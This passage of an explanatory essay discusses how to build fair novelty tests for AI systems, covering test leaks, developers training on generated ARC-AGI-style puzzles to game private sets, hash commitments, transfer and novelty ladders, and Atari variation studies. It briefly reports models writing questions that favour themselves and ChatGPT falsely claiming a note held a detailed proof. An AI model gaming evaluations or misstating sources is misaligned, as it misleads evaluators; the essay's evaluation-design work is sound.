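Today, a variation most often reaches an AI company through ordinary use of its commercial model. Companies run their large models on their own computers, so anyone who types a variation into one sends it to the company. Before the first round of First Proof, the authors switched off the setting that let the companies train on their conversations. As they read the terms, OpenAI still kept the text for 30 days and Google for three days, and Google could keep a conversation for up to three years if one of its human reviewers had looked at it.

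For the second round they used only models offered with "zero data retention", meaning that the provider promises to store nothing. They therefore could not try the problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not available on those terms and later became one of the four systems in the test. Sculley and colleagues point out that this protection works only if the provider does not change its policy and every researcher who handles the items uses the right settings every time.

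Challengers can compromise a test by publishing their own work. Martin Hairer, who set one of the first ten questions, had earlier posted a short note with a rough sketch of the proof on his homepage. In the authors' trials, ChatGPT quoted the note and wrongly claimed that it contained a detailed proof. The leak didn't produce a valid answer, but the assurance that nothing about the answer was online no longer held. Sculley and colleagues report a similar leak in a Kaggle competition on earthquake prediction, where a few teams found and used a research paper that described the test data with summary statistics and a graph.

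File names and dates can also leak information. In another Kaggle competition, on detecting signals from extraterrestrials, the organisers processed the files in order of their correct labels and forgot to reset the timestamps, so competitors could work out the answers from the dates. If Ruth sends the organisers a file called "cylinder", anyone who sees the name knows her idea. For this reason, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs tests of reasoning, labels each of its newer test games with four characters and keeps the descriptive names private.

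Testing the program on Ruth's game gives the company records of the game, and it may train its next version on them. If the game were reused a year later, a good score would not show that the program could handle a task its builders did not foresee.

People who pay for a test may expect to see it. FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI assembled and keeps mostly private. Abouzaid and colleagues report that OpenAI, which funded the collection, has access to some of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI made the funding public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

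Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement, and the score may have been sound, but outsiders could not check. A developer with access to a test can also benefit without training on it, for instance by seeing which kinds of problem need more practice or by choosing the version of a model that scores best. In a challenge set by outsiders, a written funding agreement should bar funders from seeing any variation before the results come out, and the organisers should publish that agreement before the test.

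An AI agent with internet access may also look for test material itself, as NIST, the US standards agency, warns.

### How training absorbed ARC-AGI-1 and 2

A developer who never sees the secret variations can still prepare for them by producing huge numbers of similar ones. The best-documented suspicion of this concerns ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns one into the other, which is different for each puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. The organisers published some puzzles as examples and scored systems on others that they kept private.

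*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could get round this. The developer asks a model to invent and solve more puzzles of the same kind, and uses a checking program to throw out the wrong solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to the right ones, and repeats the process with the improved model. After millions of puzzles, almost any private puzzle will resemble one from training, so the model has little left to work out during the test. This works only if the private puzzles are of the same general kind as the public ones, as they were in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.

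The foundation believes that this has happened with the leading models. Its main published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test presented grids as rows of numbers, and the prompt neither named ARC-AGI nor said that the numbers stood for colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the same colours that ARC-AGI assigns to them. Even if it had guessed from only the ten colours ARC-AGI uses, it would have matched both numbers only about one time in 90.

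This is strong evidence that the model had trained on material about ARC-AGI, but much weaker evidence of anything more, such as a leak of private puzzles or training on millions of newly generated ones. The colour code appears wherever people discuss the public puzzles, so a model could have picked it up from ordinary web pages. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, say they can't tell whether the developers trained on ARC-AGI material on purpose, or how much it raised the scores.

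In one openly documented case, the team NVARC won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 with a score of 24% after making heavy use of artificially generated puzzles. The team also trained its model further during the test, on the examples in each puzzle, so we can't tell from the score how much the generated puzzles contributed.

The checkers company could do the same if it guessed how the challengers work. Suppose the rules of checkers have 12 entries and each has 20 sensible alternatives. There are then 240 games that differ from checkers in one entry and 26,400 that differ in two. The company could generate all of them and train its program on each, which would cover Ruth's, Piotr's, Hana's and Joel's games even if it didn't know which ones they had chosen. Keeping the four games secret would not help, because the method for making them was easy to guess.

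The foundation concludes that private tests must differ in kind from anything public, and it applied this principle to the private sets of ARC-AGI-3. By the same principle, the organisers of the checkers test should not publish a sample variation for each type of change they plan to use. At least one challenger should also make a change that no list of alternatives would include, such as adding a piece that both players may move.

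### Keeping the secret and proving it

The simplest protection is to use each variation only once, as First Proof does. It set new problems for each of its rounds in February, June and October 2026 and plans another round for January 2027. This makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. In October the leading entrant, a program called ProofCouncil, solved nine problems out of ten, two more than in June. The models behind it had improved since June, but the problems were also different, and nobody can say exactly how the two sets compare in difficulty.

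Organisers who want to compare successive versions of a program can ask for twice as many variations as they need, divide them at random, and keep one half unopened for the next version. The halves should then be about equally hard, apart from luck. However, the challengers have to keep their variations secret for longer, and somebody else may publish a similar game in the meantime.

A second protection is to run the program on a computer with no network connection, so that nothing can get out. Kaggle does this in some competitions, where entrants hand in their models and Kaggle runs them on its own computers. The organisers can easily do the same with the checkers program, which would fit on a laptop. But the companies with the strongest language models do not hand them over. First Proof's organisers ran the second round on cloud computers they controlled, but the software still had to send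 every problem over the internet to the companies' models.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a sealed machine. In October First Proof included an open-weight model, Kimi K3, for the first time. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the team that entered Kimi K3 ran it themselves, and every solution submitted from it contained major errors. In research mathematics, at least, the models that organisers can seal off completely are not yet the ones people most want to test.

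Organisers can also collect the programs before the test problems exist. In the Konwinski Prize, a Kaggle competition on repairing software, entrants submitted their models, the organisers froze them for three months, and the test then used problems that programmers had reported in the meantime, so no entrant could have trained on them. The checkers company could likewise hand over a sealed copy of its program before Ruth and the others start writing, so that their drafts could not reach the program before the test. This doesn't help with a game that is older than its author realises, such as Joel's, and by the time of the test the company may have a newer program that it would rather talk about.

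When the questions have to be public, the organisers can still protect the answers. In February the First Proof organisers posted their ten questions with encrypted answers, then released the answers about a week later. This kept people from copying the official solutions, but it couldn't show who had done the work on the other solutions. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement, and that its process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation would require. For the second round the organisers therefore ran every test themselves. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, they also turned down offers to test companies' internal models, because they had decided to test only models that the public could use.

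Even if Ruth keeps her rules secret until the test, a company whose program loses on the cylinder may suspect that she changed them after watching it play. She can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the rules beforehand. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second file that gives the same one. Ruth posts the string on a public site that records the date. After the test she publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

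A hash can give away a file whose contents are easy to guess. If the company suspects that Ruth's file is a single sentence about the edges of the board, it can hash a few thousand likely sentences and look for a match. Ruth prevents this by adding a long string of random characters to the file before she hashes it. Ruth could cheat by posting hashes of five different games and later revealing only the one that the program lost. To prevent this, the organisers should publish one numbered list of hashes before the test and require the challengers to reveal every file on it.

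A matching hash proves that the file existed when the hash was posted and has not changed since. Ruth could still have shown the file to someone, so the organisers also need a signed record of everyone who saw each variation, when they saw it, and which models they tried it on.

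## Devising the variations

Ruth, Piotr, Hana and Joel each changed whatever rule occurred to them. If the program loses all four games, the audience won't know whether it could handle smaller changes, and if it wins them all, they won't know what changes would have defeated it. A better set ranges from changes that should hardly matter to changes that leave little of ordinary checkers, so that the results show roughly how large a change the program can handle.

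A programmer can make some changes larger or smaller. Ruth's cylinder adds seven diagonal links between the left and right edges of the board. She could open one link in one game, three in another and all seven in a third. If the program plays well with three links and badly with seven, she can try five. If it blunders as soon as a piece can use the single link, it has probably never considered moves across the edge.

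Changes also differ in kind. Challengers can borrow from two published lists, both from DARPA programmes, that order kinds of change roughly by their distance from the original task.

### The transfer levels

DARPA's Transfer Learning programme, which began in 2005, studied whether a system that had learned one task would do better at a related one. It catalogued ten levels of relation between the old task and the new. Klenk and Forbus used the first six, which they call near transfer, in *Measuring the level of transfer learning by an AP Physics problem-solver* (2007). Their fuller account, *Analogical model formulation for transfer learning in AP Physics* (2009), illustrates these six levels with a school physics problem. A ball drops from a 200-metre building, and the student must work out how far it falls in the first 4 seconds. Taking gravity as 10 m/s², the answer is ½ × 10 × 4², or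 80 metres.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parameterisation | The numbers, but not what happens | The building is 500 m tall and the ball falls for 3 seconds. |
| 2. Extrapolation | The numbers, by enough to alter what happens | The building is 80 m tall and the question asks about 5 seconds. |
| 3. Restructuring | The quantity to be found | How long does the ball take to fall 80 m? |
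| 4. Extending | Distracting information appears | The ball has a mass of 5 kg. |
| 5. Restyling | The everyday objects | A crate falls off a cliff. |
| 6. Composing | The solver must combine two problems | On an airless planet, an astronaut throws a ball up at 4 m/s and it rises 5 m. The astronaut then drops it from a 100 m building. How far does it fall in 4 seconds? |

Extrapolation reveals whether a solver is only putting numbers into a formula. The formula gives 125 metres for 5 seconds, but the ball hits the ground after falling 80 metres. In the composing example, the solver first has to calculate the planet's gravity from the throw, as 4² ÷ (2 × 5) = 1.6 m/s², and then use it to calculate the fall, as ½ × 1.6 × 4² = 12.8 metres. The catalogue's four higher levels, from abstracting to differing, cover tasks that have less and less in common with the original.

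The wording of a rule doesn't settle its level. Hana changed only one number, the row on which men become kings, but her game is closer to extrapolation than to parameterisation because a good player has to drop a familiar plan. In ordinary checkers, players keep a few men on their home row to stop enemy men from reaching it. When men become kings on the sixth row, the men on the home row are two rows too far back to stop them.

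### An outside test of a physics program

Klenk and Forbus tested a program called Companion, which started with some basic mathematics and a large store of everyday concepts, but no equations of physics. It learned from worked solutions like those in textbooks. When given a new problem, it found the most similar solved one, matched the parts (ball with crate, building with cliff) and carried over the equations and assumptions.

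The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which administers the AP Physics exam to American high-school students, designed the test without detailed knowledge of how Companion learned. ETS also ran the program itself, by remote access. Software generated the problems from templates, and Klenk and Forbus had seen examples from fewer than half of the templates beforehand. The problems were written in logical notation instead of English and covered four types of question, which make up about a fifth of the mechanics part of the exam.

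ETS gave Companion each set of problems twice, once after receiving 20 solved problems and once without them. A set had four quizzes of four problems, and Companion got the worked solutions after each quiz. ETS then reset its memory. The main measure was the jump start, or how much better Companion did on the first quiz with the 20 solved problems. Without them it always scored zero on that quiz, because it knew no equations.

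The jump start was 88 percentage points each at parameterisation, extending and restyling, 50 at extrapolation, 44 at composing and 25 at restructuring, for an average of 63.8. The third of the six levels was therefore the hardest for Companion, and the fifth was as easy as the first.

Klenk and Forbus attributed most of the failures to human error. Some problems lacked a necessary fact or a correct answer choice. Companion's algebra routines could not handle some of the equations. On one kind of question, which made up a quarter of those at the restructuring level, it tried every answer choice in turn, which was too slow. They also found that a mistake in some worked solutions had led Companion to assume a wrong acceleration that happened to produce the right answer.

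They corrected these faults and reran the test themselves, because budget cuts had ended ETS's part in it. This time the jump start was 100 points at each of the first five levels and 75 at composing. That is good evidence that the method of drawing analogies worked, which was what they wanted to test. It is much weaker evidence about unanticipated problems, because by then they had studied the failures and written a new strategy for the questions that had taken too long. The average of 63.8 from ETS's own test is the better figure for that purpose.

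### The novelty levels of SAIL-ON

SAIL-ON's ladder sorts changes by the part of the world they affect. Doctor and colleagues group its eight levels into changes to single entities (objects, agents and actions), changes to several entities at once (relations and interactions), and complex phenomena (rules, goals and events). In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) built an example of each level in Angry Birds, a video game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They tested 47 people and 11 programs on these examples. The percentages below are the share of altered tasks that players passed after some practice.

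| Level | What is new | Example in Angry Birds | People | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | An inanimate thing | A pig or block has a new colour. | 95% | 80% |
| 2. Agents | Something that acts by itself | A fan blows objects to the right. | 85% | 73% |
| 3. Actions | What another agent does | An air current that was already in the game pushes up harder. | 78% | 63% |
| 4. Relations | How things are arranged | The slingshot is on the right instead of the left. | 97% | 0% |
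| 5. Interactions | How things affect one another | Round wooden blocks repel each other and attract other objects. | 69% | 75% |
| 6. Rules, or environments | A condition that holds everywhere | Gravity pulls upwards. | 92% | 3% |
| 7. Goals | What another agent aims at | The air current pushes objects down instead of up. | 78% | 54% |
| 8. Events | A series of changes that no agent chose | A storm starts when the first bird dies. | 76% | 29% |

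The programs' scores did not fall steadily as the levels rose. They scored zero when the slingshot moved to the other side, which people found the easiest change. Gamage and colleagues explain that the learning programs aimed with a ready-made trajectory planner, which worked only under normal conditions. Those programs could not have adapted to the moved slingshot or the reversed gravity without adjusting the planner. The 3% score for reversed gravity came from a program that shot at random. The comparison with people is also inexact, because the programs had 40 altered tasks to practise on and people had four.

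DARPA had warned that the order of the levels might be wrong. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), presents the ladder as a first prototype that may have missing or redundant levels. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) adds that some changes fit more than one level and others may fit none.

Even two changes of the same kind can differ greatly in their effect. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) gives an example from Monopoly, where a player must own every property of one colour before building houses on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, are both blue. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build on it at once, and a good player will rush to buy it, but if both turn lime green, nothing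 important changes. SAIL-ON's teams therefore also graded changes as easy, medium or hard.

The ladder is therefore most useful as a checklist. Challengers who go through it will notice if, for instance, all their ideas so far are changes to rules. They still have to judge the difficulty of each change separately.

Gamage and colleagues also took two precautions that challengers can copy. They designed each altered task so that nobody could complete it without dealing with the change, and they paired it with an ordinary task that had a different solution, so that repeating the old shot would fail. In checkers, blocking a corner square that few games reach would rarely test whether a program can handle the change. The researchers also applied all eight changes to five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, to see whether a program that handled a change in one could handle it in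 another. Ruth could likewise start some games on her board from the usual opening and others from an endgame with a few kings.

### Changing the goal

SAIL-ON's level for goals covers only other agents' goals, but a challenger can also change what the system itself has to achieve. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) allows for this by separating changes to how a world works from changes to its starting situations and to the measure of success.

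The best-known examples concern Frostbite, a 1983 Atari video game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. DQN, a neural network that learned Atari games from the screen and the score, played Frostbite for the equivalent of 924 hours but scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer with about two hours' practice. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, argued that DQN would also do terribly if anyone changed its goal without retraining it. They listed eleven goals that a person could take up immediately, including getting the lowest possible score, getting as close as possible to 300 points without going over, touching every ice floe exactly once, and beating a friend by only a little. They offered the list as a thought experiment and did not run it as a test.

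Changing only the goal is a good test of whether a system has learned how a game works or only which moves bring points. But some of the goals make poor variations. A system asked to get the lowest possible score could succeed by never moving, without understanding the game. Finishing with a score just under 300 is harder, because the player has to know what each action is worth and when to stop.

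This criticism of DQN is now out of date. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari collection, including Frostbite, although it still trained separately on each one. A challenger can now ask a language model in words to score exactly 300 points, without anyone retraining it. A fair test is whether the model then plays well enough to reach that score.

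### Changing the layout and the mechanics

In Breakout, another Atari game, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, changed the positions and behaviour of the game's objects. Their system learned rules about these objects, for example that when the ball hits a brick, the brick disappears and the player scores. It planned its moves by working backwards from the points it could win. They compared it with A3C, a widely used neural-network method of the time. Both systems learned an ordinary version of Breakout and then played the altered games with no further training.

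When the paddle sat slightly higher than usual, Schema Networks averaged about 41 points a game, and the better of two versions of A3C averaged about 11. With an unbreakable wall in the middle of the screen, the scores were 35 and 10. Another game replaced the bricks with a target that jumped to a random place after each hit, and the scores were 21 and 7. The last game had no bricks and three balls to keep in play, with a penalty for each ball lost. Schema Networks scored about zero, which is nearly perfect, and A3C scored about −18.

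The raised paddle is the smallest of these changes, and the ball still bounces as before. A3C had probably tied its moves to exact positions on the screen. A challenger who tried only the juggling game would have seen A3C fail but would not have learned how small a change could make it fail. This is a good reason to include variations very close to the original game, even when they look too easy.

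The comparison favoured Schema Networks in some ways. The system received the ball, paddle and bricks as separate objects, so it did not have to find them in the image. One version of A3C also received information about the objects, but it did not do much better. Kansky and colleagues also chose the variations themselves and knew what their system was good at, so the results don't show developer-aware generalisation. Since 2017, a collection called HackAtari has made altered Atari games available to researchers, and language models have become able to read a description of a changed game and write a program to play it.

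### Adding a fact

In *Elaboration Tolerance* (1998), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a different way to think about variations: add a fact to a problem and see how much of the program's knowledge has to be rewritten. A program is more elaboration-tolerant if it needs less rewriting, and ideally adding a sentence to its knowledge is enough.

McCarthy's example was an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat them. Programmers commonly describe each situation by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank, so the start is (3, 3, 1) and the goal is (0, 0, 0). There are only 32 combinations, so a computer can search them all in an instant.

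McCarthy listed about twenty elaborations, which require very different changes to this program. If the boat holds three, the programmer changes one number. If there are four missionaries and four cannibals, the programmer again changes only the numbers, but the puzzle no longer has a solution, and the program should detect that. In another version, each bank has one oar, and two people can't cross without both oars. The programmer needs to add a fourth number for the oars and new rules about who can row. If one missionary can walk on water, counting missionaries is no longer enough, because they are not all alike.

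A person can absorb any of these facts as soon as somebody mentions it. The three-number program solves the original puzzle, but only because its programmer left out every detail that didn't matter to that puzzle, and the elaborations reintroduce some of those details.

The same question is useful in a challenge. Ruth's cylinder needs only a small edit to a table of neighbouring squares, but if the rule about safe edges is scattered through thousands of lines of code, changing it may take weeks. Either way, the organisers should note who does the rewriting. If an engineer does it, the result is not evidence that the program learned, as with the repair periods in DARPA's knowledge-base project.

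With a language model, adding the sentence takes no effort. The difficulty is in getting the model to take the new fact into account. Researchers who test models with altered language tasks often look for cases where the model gives the well-known answer to the old puzzle instead.

### Eight variations on checkers

Suppose each challenger now writes a second game and can consult the ladders. The table lists all eight games roughly from near to far, by how much of an ordinary good player's knowledge still applies.

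| Variation | Level | Shortcut it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| One square near the middle is blocked (Hana) | Objects | Replaying stored openings |
| Men become kings on the sixth row (Hana) | Rules; extrapolation on the transfer ladder | Guarding the home row to prevent enemy kings |
| Players may decline a capture (Piotr) | Rules | Giving up a man to force an enemy piece out of position |
| The left and right edges join (Ruth) | Relations | Treating men at the side as safe |
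| After each side's fifteenth move, the two playable squares at the centre vanish with anything on them (Joel) | Events | Always heading for the centre |
| Captured men stay on the board and change sides (Piotr) | Interactions | Swapping pieces whenever ahead |
| A neutral piece moves after each round and removes any man it catches (Ruth) | Agents | Looking ahead as if only the two players could change the board |
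| The player who runs out of moves wins (Joel) | Goals | Counting pieces to see who is ahead |

In Piotr's second game, captured men change sides, which makes a good checkers strategy useless. In ordinary checkers, a player with eight men against six does well to swap pieces, because seven against five is a bigger relative advantage. In Piotr's game, a swap takes the players from eight against six to nine against five and then back again, so a program gains nothing by offering swaps.

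The challengers should write the last column before the test, so that it serves as a set of predictions. If the program depends on safe edges, it should do badly on Ruth's cylinder and about as well as usual when players may decline captures. Without written predictions, the challengers could easily invent a shortcut afterwards to explain whichever games the program lost.

None of the eight belongs to the action level. The challengers could add one that does by letting the opponent pass once per game. That would spoil endgame plans that depend on the opponent having to make a bad move.

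Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. The first is a game of ordinary checkers on a purple board. If the program loses that game, the fault is probably in the harness, and the organisers can find it before they draw conclusions from the harder games. The second is a combination, such as Joel's reversed goal on Ruth's cylinder, which corresponds to composing on the transfer ladder. If the program can handle each change separately but not both together, the trouble lies in combining them, which the challengers could not tell from testing the combination alone.

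One game per level is also weak evidence, since the program might happen to handle the neutral piece but no other variation of that kind. The challengers should have two or three more games ready for the level where the results seem to change from passes to failures.

### Variations written by software

Writing good games by hand is slow, and software can produce far more of them. In *NovPhy*, people designed the 40 combinations of a change and a physical situation, and a generator then made 350 tasks from each by moving objects around and adding distractions. Generating tasks this way tests, with little effort, whether a program can handle a change reliably, but it doesn't add new kinds of change, because every task made from one design has the same solution.

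Kejriwal and Thomas describe GNOME, a Monopoly simulator that can make hundreds of changes to the game and combine them. One team writes the changes, and other teams build the players. Some changes have effects that are easy to miss. For example, when players roll three or more dice instead of two, they are less likely to land on the same colour group twice in a row, so owning a whole group brings in less rent.

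A person still had to think of each type of change, a step Molineaux and colleagues want to remove. They point out that experts have built existing tests of this kind by hand, each for a single environment. Their formal language describes the objects, actions and events of any suitable world, so software can alter any part of the description and produce an unlimited supply of changes. But most random changes to a game are pointless or ruin it. Molineaux and colleagues aim for novelty first and leave users to add constraints that keep the games worth playing.

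In its call for proposals, DARPA preferred generators with unpredictable output to programs that pick from a long list of prepared situations. Unpredictable output makes it harder for developers to guess the situations in advance, but the organisers would still have to keep the generator secret, unlike Pell's, which was public.

Language models can also set the tasks. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), models take turns writing short pieces of code and asking one another what the code will print. Software runs the code to get the right answer, so nobody has to judge the replies. A question counts only if the code runs, the model that set it can supply nine different wrong answers, and the question is not too similar to that model's earlier ones. In a trial with six models, the weaker ones set questions that reliably distinguished the stronger ones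 from one another, which is encouraging for people who need to test systems more capable than themselves.

Gould and colleagues also found that models could write questions that favoured themselves. The prompt encouraged this by rewarding models for questions that they could answer and their rivals could not. Still, the finding is a good reason not to let the system under test, or another model from the same company, write the variations. Models from different companies have also learned from much of the same text, so a rule change that one model readily produces may be familiar to another.

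The method also depends on tasks whose answers a computer can check. For a new board game, software can check that the players have legal moves and that games come to an end, but it can't as easily check whether the game rewards skill.

For the checkers test, it makes sense for people to think of the rule changes and for software to vary their size. Ruth decides to join the edges, and a program produces boards with one to seven links. The challengers can also ask a model for a few hundred rule changes and look for kinds they had overlooked. They should do this on a sealed machine so that the list can't reach the company.

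## Checking that a variation is fair

If the checkers program loses every game on Ruth's cylinder, the company could blame the test, and it might be right. Her game may be harder than ordinary checkers. Her rules may be ambiguous, or may leave one side no way to win. The harness may describe the joined edges in a form the program can't read. In any of these cases, a loss would not show that the program failed to learn. The organisers therefore need to check for these problems before the test, when nobody knows yet whom the findings will help.

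### Six checks

The organisers start by confirming that someone can succeed at the task. Test-setters sometimes get this wrong. Some of the physics problems that ETS gave Companion lacked a necessary fact or a correct answer, and McCarthy's river puzzle has no solution with four missionaries and four cannibals. A computer can check whether a small puzzle is solvable by searching every possibility. For a larger task, one success shows that it is possible, while a failure is inconclusive. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, trained new game-playing programs on nine altered Atari games. The programs learned to score in seven but never scored a point in the other two, even though people who tried those two did better than they had on the originals.

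Challengers should also check that the software actually makes the change. Pong, an early video version of table tennis, stores the opponent's position in two memory cells. The game soon overwrites any outside change to one of them, so a challenger who picked that cell would end up testing ordinary Pong.

The next check is whether the instructions make clear what counts as success. *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (Jilk, 2021) proposes a test in which any outsider may write questions, but a sample of people must first answer each one, and several graders mark the same answers. A question is probably ambiguous if people's answers to it vary a lot, and the scoring guide is too loose if the graders' marks do. For a board game, the organisers can give the written rules to two people who have never spoken to the challenger, ask both which moves are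 legal and whether anyone has won in the same twenty positions, and rewrite the rules wherever the two disagree.

Then people attempt the task with the same information that the system will get. Jilk suggests keeping questions on which people average 75 to 90%. He would reject any on which they average below 50%, because a challenger who wants the system to fail can always make it fail by asking something obscure. He would also reject questions that everybody gets right, because a trivial system might get them right too. The ARC Prize Foundation likewise had people play its ARC-AGI-3 games.

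Random play should fail in a fair variation. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran general AI models on 20 unaltered Atari games. To test whether a game was informative, they checked, among other things, whether the best model beat random moves by at least 0.8 standard deviations. In the checkers challenge, a player who picks legal moves at random should lose nearly every game to the club players. Joel's reversed goal needs particular care because the aim of his game is to give pieces away, which careless players do anyway.

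Finally, the organisers check that the system can read the task and carry out its moves. In the Atari game Assault, an enemy shot reaches the player about a fifth of a second after it appears, so Fu and colleagues paused the game while each model chose its move. They also asked the models questions about what was on the screen. Accuracy ranged from 61 to 100% on questions about which objects were present and where they were, but from 47 to 74% on questions about how they were moving. A model that can't tell which way a ball is going will fail almost any variation of a ball game.

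How a model is shown its own past moves can matter as much. In the later part of each run of Breakout, Gemini 2.5 Flash did nothing on 49% of its turns when the harness sent it the entire history of the run, but on under 1% when the harness sent a short selection.

Changing the form of the input can also change the task. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 talk, describes giving AI models simple grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. When the models saw pictures, they sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid, which is a failure of performance more than of competence. They did much better when numbers stood for the colours, but one model looked for patterns in the numbers, which a person looking at colours could not do.

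For the checkers program, the organisers can set up a few positions from each new game, inspect what the harness passes on, and try one move of each new kind. They should use a sealed copy of the program and delete it afterwards, because this check reveals part of the variation.

### Games that people find no harder

A variation can pass all six checks and still be harder than the original, and then anyone's score would drop. A good way to avoid this is to choose changes that should make a game easier or leave it as hard as before, as Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. If people do at least as well after the change and a program does much worse, greater difficulty for people can't explain the program's drop.

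By then the HackAtari collection held more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The games' owners have never released the code, so HackAtari's software overwrites a game's memory during play. *JAXtari* (2026) describes newer versions of Atari games, rebuilt from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of neural-network agent, programs that learn to play by trial and error, on 32 HackAtari variations of 17 games. Each agent had trained on the ordinary version of one game, typically for 200 million frames, and then played the altered versions with no further training.

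Of the 160 people recruited online who completed the study, the researchers kept the results of 128, dropping those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. Each person was given one of 15 games and spent 10 to 15 minutes practicing the original, 15 minutes playing it for a score, and 15 minutes playing one variation. Everyone received £7 and could earn up to £3 more for good scores.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games, while the agents mostly got much worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the six agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. The table gives average scores before and after the change for six of the games, using IMPALA and DQN, the agent that had struggled with Frostbite, as examples.

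| Game and change | People | DQN | IMPALA | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (cross a busy road): all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 0 → 0.5 |
| Pong: the opponent stays still after hitting the ball | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −21 → −21 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 1 → 1 |
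| Bank Heist: two police cars give constant chase | 269 → 242 | 1,064 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 13 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 244 → 202 |

The Pong result has the clearest explanation. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, and the agents had learned to judge the ball's height from that paddle. Researchers had missed this shortcut because the usual tool for seeing which parts of the screen influence an agent highlighted the ball as well as both paddles, as it would for an agent that was following the ball. In the altered game, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before, but five of the six kinds of agent went from winning to losing heavily.

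Blüml and colleagues subtracted the random player's score before calculating each change, and one variation of Asterix shows why. In that variation, the average score of an agent called i-DQN rose from 4,017 to 6,269, a gain of 56%. But the random player's score also rose, from 219 to 2,063. After subtracting it, i-DQN's gain is about 11%.

People did worse on the variations of two games. The Bank Heist variation adds a constant chase but also gives a larger reward for each robbery, so it could raise or lower scores, and people's scores fell slightly. In Ms. Pac-Man, people lost 37% of their margin over random play. Blüml and colleagues suggest that they were tired or had habits that suited only the old maze. DQN lost 90%, so difficulty probably doesn't explain all of its drop, but the comparison is less clean than in Pong.

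The human study has weaknesses that the checkers organisers could avoid. It had only eight or nine people per game. In Space Invaders, people's average score rose from 238 to 287, but the margins of error overlap widely. Everyone played the original first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. It would be better to have half the players start with the variation. People may also have known what to expect, because a sample instruction screen names the change ("All cars are stopped"). The agents received no such message.

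People could also learn during their 15 minutes on the variation, whereas the agents' learning was switched off, as in the check with a frozen copy of the checkers program. The study therefore shows that the agents relied on features of the original games, but it doesn't show that they were unable to learn the new ones. Delfosse and colleagues had already found that new agents trained on the altered Pong won by 18 points on average, while agents trained on ordinary Pong lost the altered game by about 13.

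Some of the drops need a different explanation. In Kangaroo, the player scores by punching monkeys as well as by reaching a lost joey, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents go after the monkeys. Removing the monkeys also removes those points. Kangaroo was one of the two games in which newly trained agents never scored, so the zeros in the table are weak evidence that agents learned a shortcut from the original game.

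Even after their scores dropped, some agents still played better than the people in the study. IMPALA scored 76 on the red version of Breakout, against 10 for people. The paper's title therefore overstates the result if readers take it to mean that people outplayed the agents. The researchers measured how well each player's skill held up after a small change to the game.

The results also don't carry over to today's general models, because each of these agents had trained on a single game and could do nothing else. A general model has different weaknesses. It can read a sentence saying that the cars have stopped, and it has no particular reason to have learned Pong by watching the opponent's paddle. Fu and colleagues found that agents trained for a single game ranked first on 14 of the 16 unaltered games where a comparison was possible. Stronger models have since succeeded the general models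 in that study, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis gave people and several GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They then repeated the puzzles with the alphabet in a new order, or with symbols in place of letters. People solved the new versions about as well as the old ones, but the models did substantially worse. Those models are now old, but anyone can give the same kind of puzzle to a new one.

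### Whether people are the right yardstick

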